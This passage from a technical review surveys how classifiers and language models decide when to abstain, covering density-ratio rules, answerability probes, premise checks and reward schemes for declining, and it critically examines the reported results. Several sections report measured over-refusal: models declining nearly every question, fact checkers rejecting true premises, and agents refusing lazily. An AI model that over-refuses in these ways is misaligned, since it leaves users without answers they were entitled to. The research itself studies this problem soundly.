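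Let $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $P_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of an input *x* among familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Rejecting *x* costs $c_{\text{in}} P_{\text{in}}(x)$. Accepting it risks both of the other mistakes. Comparing the two costs and dividing by $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the rule, which is to reject when

$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\left(1 - \max_y P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)\right) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

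The first term depends on the chance that the most probable label is wrong, and the second on the density ratio from the earlier sections. The second term disappears if there is no penalty for accepting unfamiliar inputs, and the rule becomes an ordinary confidence threshold. If there is no penalty for wrong labels, the rule depends only on the density ratio.

In general, the rule is a confidence threshold that rises with the density ratio. For example, if $c_{\text{in}} = 0.2$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.3$, the classifier should accept an input only if its top probability is at least 0.6 plus 0.6 times the ratio. The table applies this rule to the cat-and-dog classifier, with invented ratios.

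| Photograph | Probability of "cat" | Density ratio | Confidence required | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in daylight | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.63 | accept |
| Cat at dusk | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.63 | accept |
| Fox in daylight | 0.98 | 2 | 1.80 | reject |

The classifier is as confident about the fox as about the cat in daylight, but the rule abstains at any confidence once the ratio exceeds two thirds. It can therefore reject the fox and keep the cat at dusk, which no threshold on confidence alone could do. The ratio has to be based on something other than the pupils, since they look the same in both daylight photographs.

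Narasimhan and colleagues also prove that thresholding the maximum softmax probability (MSP) can give arbitrarily bad decisions when a class is missing from training. Suppose one photograph has a 50% chance of showing a cat and a 50% chance of showing a dog. Another has a 90% chance of showing a fox and a 5% chance each of showing a cat or a dog. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs gives both photographs an MSP of 0.5.

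A developer doesn't know the true density ratio, so Narasimhan and colleagues use an existing out-of-distribution (OOD) score instead. On ImageNet, one version beat the MSP on five of eight unfamiliar datasets and lost on three. Its worst loss was on ImageNet-O, which contains photographs from other ImageNet categories that a classifier had labeled confidently. Narasimhan and colleagues attribute the weak results to OOD scores that worked poorly on those datasets. A poor second signal can therefore make a rule perform worse than confidence alone.

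### What the density ratio means for a false premise

For questions, $P_{\text{in}}$ could describe sound questions and $P_{\text{out}}$ questions with a false premise. By Bayes' rule, the density ratio is then

$$\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} = \frac{P(\text{false premise} \mid x)}{P(\text{sound} \mid x)} \div \frac{P(\text{false premise})}{P(\text{sound})}$$

If a quarter of all questions have a false premise, the average odds of a false premise are 1 to 3. A question with a 50% chance of a false premise has odds of 1 to 1, so its ratio is 3.

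The question "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" is never sound, so its true ratio is infinite and the rule rejects it however confident the model is in the answer 1998. But a system can only estimate that ratio correctly if it can tell that Zuckerberg didn't start Google. A system that looked only at the form "When did X start Y?" would estimate a ratio near 1, because that form is common among both sound and unsound questions. Estimating the ratio is therefore the same task as detecting the false premise, and the rule doesn't make it easier.

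The rule also only accepts or rejects, so it can't choose between correcting a premise and asking for a missing fact.

### Two thresholds with separate limits

Wagner built a simpler rule for language models. The system answers only if the answer's confidence and the question's answerability score, taken from a probe, each clear their own threshold. He also set two separate limits on failures. The system may answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions. For answerable questions the limit is lenient, and the system may show up to 50% of the model's wrong answers.

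He used separate sets of SelfAware questions to choose the thresholds and to check them:

1. On the tuning set, he trained the scores and chose the thresholds that let through the most correct answers within both limits.
2. He then fixed the thresholds and counted how many unanswerable questions and wrong answers got through on a certification set.
3. For each count, he computed an exact binomial upper bound. This is the highest true rate at which a count that low would still occur 5% of the time. The policy passes if both bounds are within the limits.
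4. A third set measured coverage, here the share of correct answers that the system lets through.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the rule let through none of the 41 unanswerable questions in the certification set. If the true rate of letting them through were *p*, the chance of this result would be $(1 - p)^{41}$, which equals 5% when *p* is 0.07, so the upper bound on the rate is 7%. The rule let through three of the 18 wrong answers, which gives an upper bound of 38%. Each bound has 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence if new questions resemble those in the certification set.

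The table gives each policy's coverage on the test set and whether it passed. The learned combination is a logistic regression that merges the two scores into one.

| Model | Confidence only | Answerability only | Two thresholds | Learned combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 12%, passed | 50%, failed | 62%, failed | 88%, passed |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38%, failed | 12%, failed | 75%, failed | 75%, failed |
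| Qwen2.5 7B | 27%, passed | 55%, passed | 100%, failed | 73%, failed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31%, passed | 44%, passed | 75%, passed | 81%, passed |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 41%, failed | 35%, passed | 47%, passed | 47%, failed |

On Llama, using both signals more than doubled the coverage of confidence alone, but the test set held only 16 questions that the model answered correctly. Confidence alone covered 5 of them, the two thresholds covered 12, and the learned combination covered 13. The two thresholds also passed on only two of the five models.

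Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the data for each of the four smaller models. With Llama, the two thresholds passed in 68 splits and covered 59% on average, so the 75% came from a favorable split. With Gemma, they passed in only 18. When a policy passed, it almost always stayed within both limits on the test set.

A stricter limit on wrong answers would need more data. The certification set has only 18 wrong answers, so if a rule lets one through, the upper bound on the share it lets through is 24%. To meet a limit of 20%, the rule could not let any through.

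Wagner argues that a system needs separate thresholds if it must guarantee each error rate separately. His tables weaken this argument, because they give both bounds for the learned combination too. A clearer advantage of separate thresholds is that the developer can see which one a question missed, and can have the system reply "I'm not sure" in one case and point out a problem with the question in the other.

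SelfAware's telltale vocabulary makes it a favorable test. On the Reddit questions in CREPE, where the probe is much weaker, Wagner used only an answerability threshold and again allowed the system to answer at most 15% of false-premise questions. Four of the five models met this limit, but they answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions, which few users would accept. Given 100 questions, 25 of them with a false premise, Llama would answer about 19 of the sound questions and 2 of the others.

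### Two signals for the same kind of error

Wagner's two signals detect different problems. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) combined two signals that both predict wrong answers to answerable questions. They used logistic regression to merge an uncertainty score, such as semantic entropy, with the output of a probe trained to predict, before the model answers, whether the answer will be right. Kamath and colleagues' calibrator merged several features in much the same way.

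Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the sampled answers agree, so it can't rank those answers. Suppose 60% of a model's answers have zero entropy and 20% of those are wrong. Even the strictest threshold lets all of them through, so the error rate can't fall below 20% unless the system stops answering. A second signal can separate the tied answers.

Phillips and colleagues tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia and on two sets of medical and biological questions. The table gives the AUROCs for detecting wrong trivia answers.

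| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |

The paper reports that the combination generally improves on entropy-based scores, which is true for scores that take little compute. Adding the probe to the mean log-probability of the answer raised the AUROC in 10 of the 12 pairs of model and dataset, although the probe alone gave most of the gain. Adding it to semantic entropy raised the AUROC in only 5 pairs and lowered it in 7. With 150 test questions per pair, many of these differences could be due to chance.

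AUROC may not reflect an improvement among the most confident answers, which matter most when the permitted error rate is low. Phillips and colleagues therefore also chose thresholds for target error rates between 5% and 30% and measured how far the actual rates were from the targets. For Gemma on trivia, the average gap fell from 21.5 percentage points with semantic entropy alone to 5.7 with both signals, while the AUROC rose by only 0.03. But for Qwen on the biology questions, the average gap grew from 19.7 to 38.9 points.

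All of these questions had answers, so a probe trained this way has no examples of false premises to learn from.

### Checking only the suspicious premises

A system can also use a probe to decide which questions need a premise check. When Wagner told models to point out false assumptions in every CREPE question, they also challenged many sound premises. He then gave that instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe rated most suspicious, and used the ordinary prompt for the rest.

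| Which questions get the instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, false premises | Llama 3.1 8B, sound | Qwen2.5 7B, false premises | Qwen2.5 7B, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| A random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| The 35% most suspicious | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

The figures are the shares of questions that the model challenged. The probe helps, since the model caught fewer false premises and challenged more sound ones when the same number of questions was selected for checking at random.

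The rule improves results but leaves many errors. If a quarter of the questions have a false premise, the share of Llama's challenges that are warranted rises from about 30% to 50%. Wagner describes this as a tripling of precision, but on this mix of questions precision less than doubles. More than half of the false premises also go unchallenged.

Unlike the strict answerability threshold, this rule means the model can still answer a flagged question. If the probe wrongly flags a question but the model recognizes that the premise is sound, the user still gets an answer.

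### The cost of checking facts

Some systems check premises in more detail by having a model list a question's assumptions, verify each one, and reply based on the results. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared several such systems with simpler methods, including a plain request to answer the question. In almost all settings, the methods that did better on questions with false premises did worse on sound questions.

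They traced the problem to the verification step by giving fact checkers assumptions that were already written out. The table shows some of the results for cancer questions and for simple questions built from a database of facts.

| Fact checker | Cancer, false assumptions rejected | Cancer, true ones accepted | Database, false assumptions rejected | Database, true ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
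| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 22% | 96% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B with four retrieved passages | 94% | 42% | 95% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 33% | 92% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with web search | 96% | 31% | 94% | 76% |

A checker that rejected every assumption would score 100% in the first and third columns, so the high figures there mean little on their own. The models tended to reject any assumption they couldn't confirm. Letting Gemini reason before deciding made this worse on the cancer questions. Without outside evidence, the share of true assumptions it accepted there fell from 33% to 22%.

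These errors also accumulate when a question has more than one assumption. If a checker accepts 76% of true assumptions and its errors are independent, a question with two true assumptions passes 58% of the time.

Wang and colleagues read 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found false premises in about 13%. When they weighted their results by this rate, simply answering the question scored best. At the same rate, only about 31% of the challenges from Wagner's probe-gated Llama would be warranted.

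Their scoring favors this conclusion, however. A judge rated replies to sound questions from 1 to 5 on whether they wrongly tried to correct the user, not on whether the answer was right, so a model that never corrects anyone gets full marks on those questions. The weighting also treats a point lost on either kind of question as equally harmful. If 13% of questions have false premises, a method has to gain about 6.7 points on those questions to make up for each point it loses on sound ones. If leaving a false belief about cancer uncorrected is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary correction, a gain of 0.7 points is enough.

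### Rewarding "I don't know"

A developer can train the model to decline instead of adding a separate detector. Reinforcement learning does this by giving each sampled reply a reward and making replies with higher rewards more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward schemes that both give +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The first also gives −1 for declining, while the second gives 0.

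The training method compares several replies to the same question. If one reply is wrong and another is "I don't know", the first reward gives both −1, so the model doesn't learn to prefer either one. The second reward gives "I don't know" a higher score than the wrong reply, and a correct reply still scores higher than both.

The table gives average results for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, without any supplied documents.

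| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Reward of −1 for declining | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Training on examples of declining | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reward of 0 for declining | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

For the third row, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and relabeled a question "I don't know" if none was right. The resulting model declined about as often as the one in the last row but lost many more correct answers. The reward of 0 cut wrong answers by more than half and reduced correct ones by only about one percentage point. This is good evidence that training can teach a model to recognize some of the questions it would get wrong, but weaker evidence about unanswerable questions, because most questions in these sets have answers.

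The size of the reward for declining, like the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose, sets how sure a model must be before answering has a higher expected score than declining. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1, and declining *r*, the model's chance of being right must be above (1 + *r*)/2. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied *r* while training two models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

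| Reward for declining | Chance of being right needed to answer | Granite 3.3 2B declined | Qwen3 4B declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Before training, Granite answered 47% of the questions correctly and Qwen 68%. With a reward of 0.3 for declining, Granite would do better to decline every question unless it could identify those it had more than a 65% chance of getting right, and it declined them all. Qwen's wrong answers fell to 10%, but its correct answers also fell, to 48%. A reward that works for one model can therefore make another decline everything. The test had only about 100 questions.

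Rewards can't reinforce a reply that the model never gives. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never wrote "I don't know", and reinforcement learning alone didn't change this. Jha and colleagues first had to train it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know".

Agents that search for information have the opposite problem, since declining takes one step and searching takes many. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls the result "lazy refusal" and makes the reward for declining depend on how often the model can solve the question. If *p* is that estimated rate, the basic reward is

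$$R = 1 - \max(p, 0.05)^{\gamma}$$

If *γ* is 0.5, for instance, declining a question that the model solves a quarter of the time gives a reward of 0.5 instead of 0.75. Training then lowers this reward further if the model declines too often overall and raises it if the model declines too rarely.

### Training on questions without answers

Ordinary reinforcement learning on answerable mathematics problems makes models worse at declining unanswerable ones. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that another model had made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a condition. The reward was 1 for solving an answerable problem or declining an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise.

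Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined 30% of unanswerable word problems before the training, 8% after ordinary training, and 85% after training that included the altered problems. Its accuracy on school mathematics was 85% when the altered problems were included, compared with 90% after ordinary training. The 10% mixture barely helped the smallest model, which declined only 4% of the unanswerable word problems. Larger mixtures helped that model but tended to lower the other models' accuracy on answerable problems.

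The training also seemed to transfer to factual questions. The same 7B model declined 99% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, up from 9%. But Shi and colleagues measured accuracy on answerable questions only in mathematics. A model that declined nearly all factual questions would also get 99%, so the result doesn't establish that the model distinguishes unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

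Such over-refusal is easier to measure in *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026). Liang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. The reward was 0.3 for declining, plus 0.7 for a correct explanation. The table shows how the model did after different kinds of training.

| Training | Answerable, correct | Answerable, declined | Unanswerable, declined |
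|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| With them, no penalty for declining answerable ones | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| With them, penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

The paper compares its final model with the untrained one and concludes that the final model preserves performance on answerable questions. The second row, where the same model is trained without the unanswerable questions, is a better comparison. Accuracy on answerable questions is about ten points higher there than in the final model.

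The penalty seems mainly to have moved the model's threshold for declining. If the tendency to decline follows a normal distribution with equal spread for both kinds of question, the last two rows each correspond to an AUROC of about 0.82. Training as a whole did make the model better at telling the two kinds apart, since the original model declined answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones. The trained model also correctly explained the problem in 55% of the unanswerable questions, up from under 1%.

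Most of this gain was on questions from the same sources as the training data. On Abstain-QA, which the model had not seen, the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose only from 30% to 40%, and the share of answerable ones from 15% to 17%. Results also varied widely in *TIAR* (2026), which extends the reward from *TruthRL* to unanswerable questions. Its models declined nearly all the unanswerable questions in one test set but fewer than half in another. Abstention learned through training can evidently fail on questions close to the training distribution.

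### Stating the price of a mistake

Developers who can't retrain a model can use the prompt to describe the rewards for answering and abstaining. The I-CALM prompt asks for an answer and a confidence rating, states a payoff for each outcome, and adds five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a correct answer was worth 1 point, a wrong answer −1, and "I don't know" 0.4.

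Zong and colleagues compared it with the simpler method of asking for a confidence rating and withholding the answers rated lowest. They set the simpler method's threshold so that both methods answered the same share of questions from PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure things.

| Model | Questions answered | Wrong among these, confidence threshold | Wrong among these, I-CALM |
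|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 32.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 33.0% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 57.1% | 51.5% |

I-CALM was clearly better only on Llama. The paper reports that it improved abstention quality by an average of 28.7%, measured by how much more often a model declines questions it would get wrong than ones it would get right. Quality rose 78% on Llama and 16% on Gemini but fell 8% on GPT-5 mini.

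The I-CALM prompt has a stronger advantage over telling a model to say "I don't know" when unsure. That instruction made Llama decline 99.8% of the questions and GPT-5 mini 71%. Asking for a confidence rating seems to prevent some of this over-refusal. When the researchers removed that request from I-CALM, GPT-5 mini answered 25% of the questions, down from 56%.

The models don't use the payoffs to calculate whether to answer. If a wrong answer loses 100 points, answering is worthwhile only with at least a 99.4% chance of being right. Yet when the penalty rose from 1 to 100, GPT-5 mini's error rate barely changed, going from 41.8% to 42.5%. When declining earned 40 points and a correct answer earned 1, the model should always have declined, but GPT-5 mini still gave about two thirds of the correct answers it was capable of. Every question in these tests had an answer, so how such payoffs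 affect replies to questions with false premises is still unknown.
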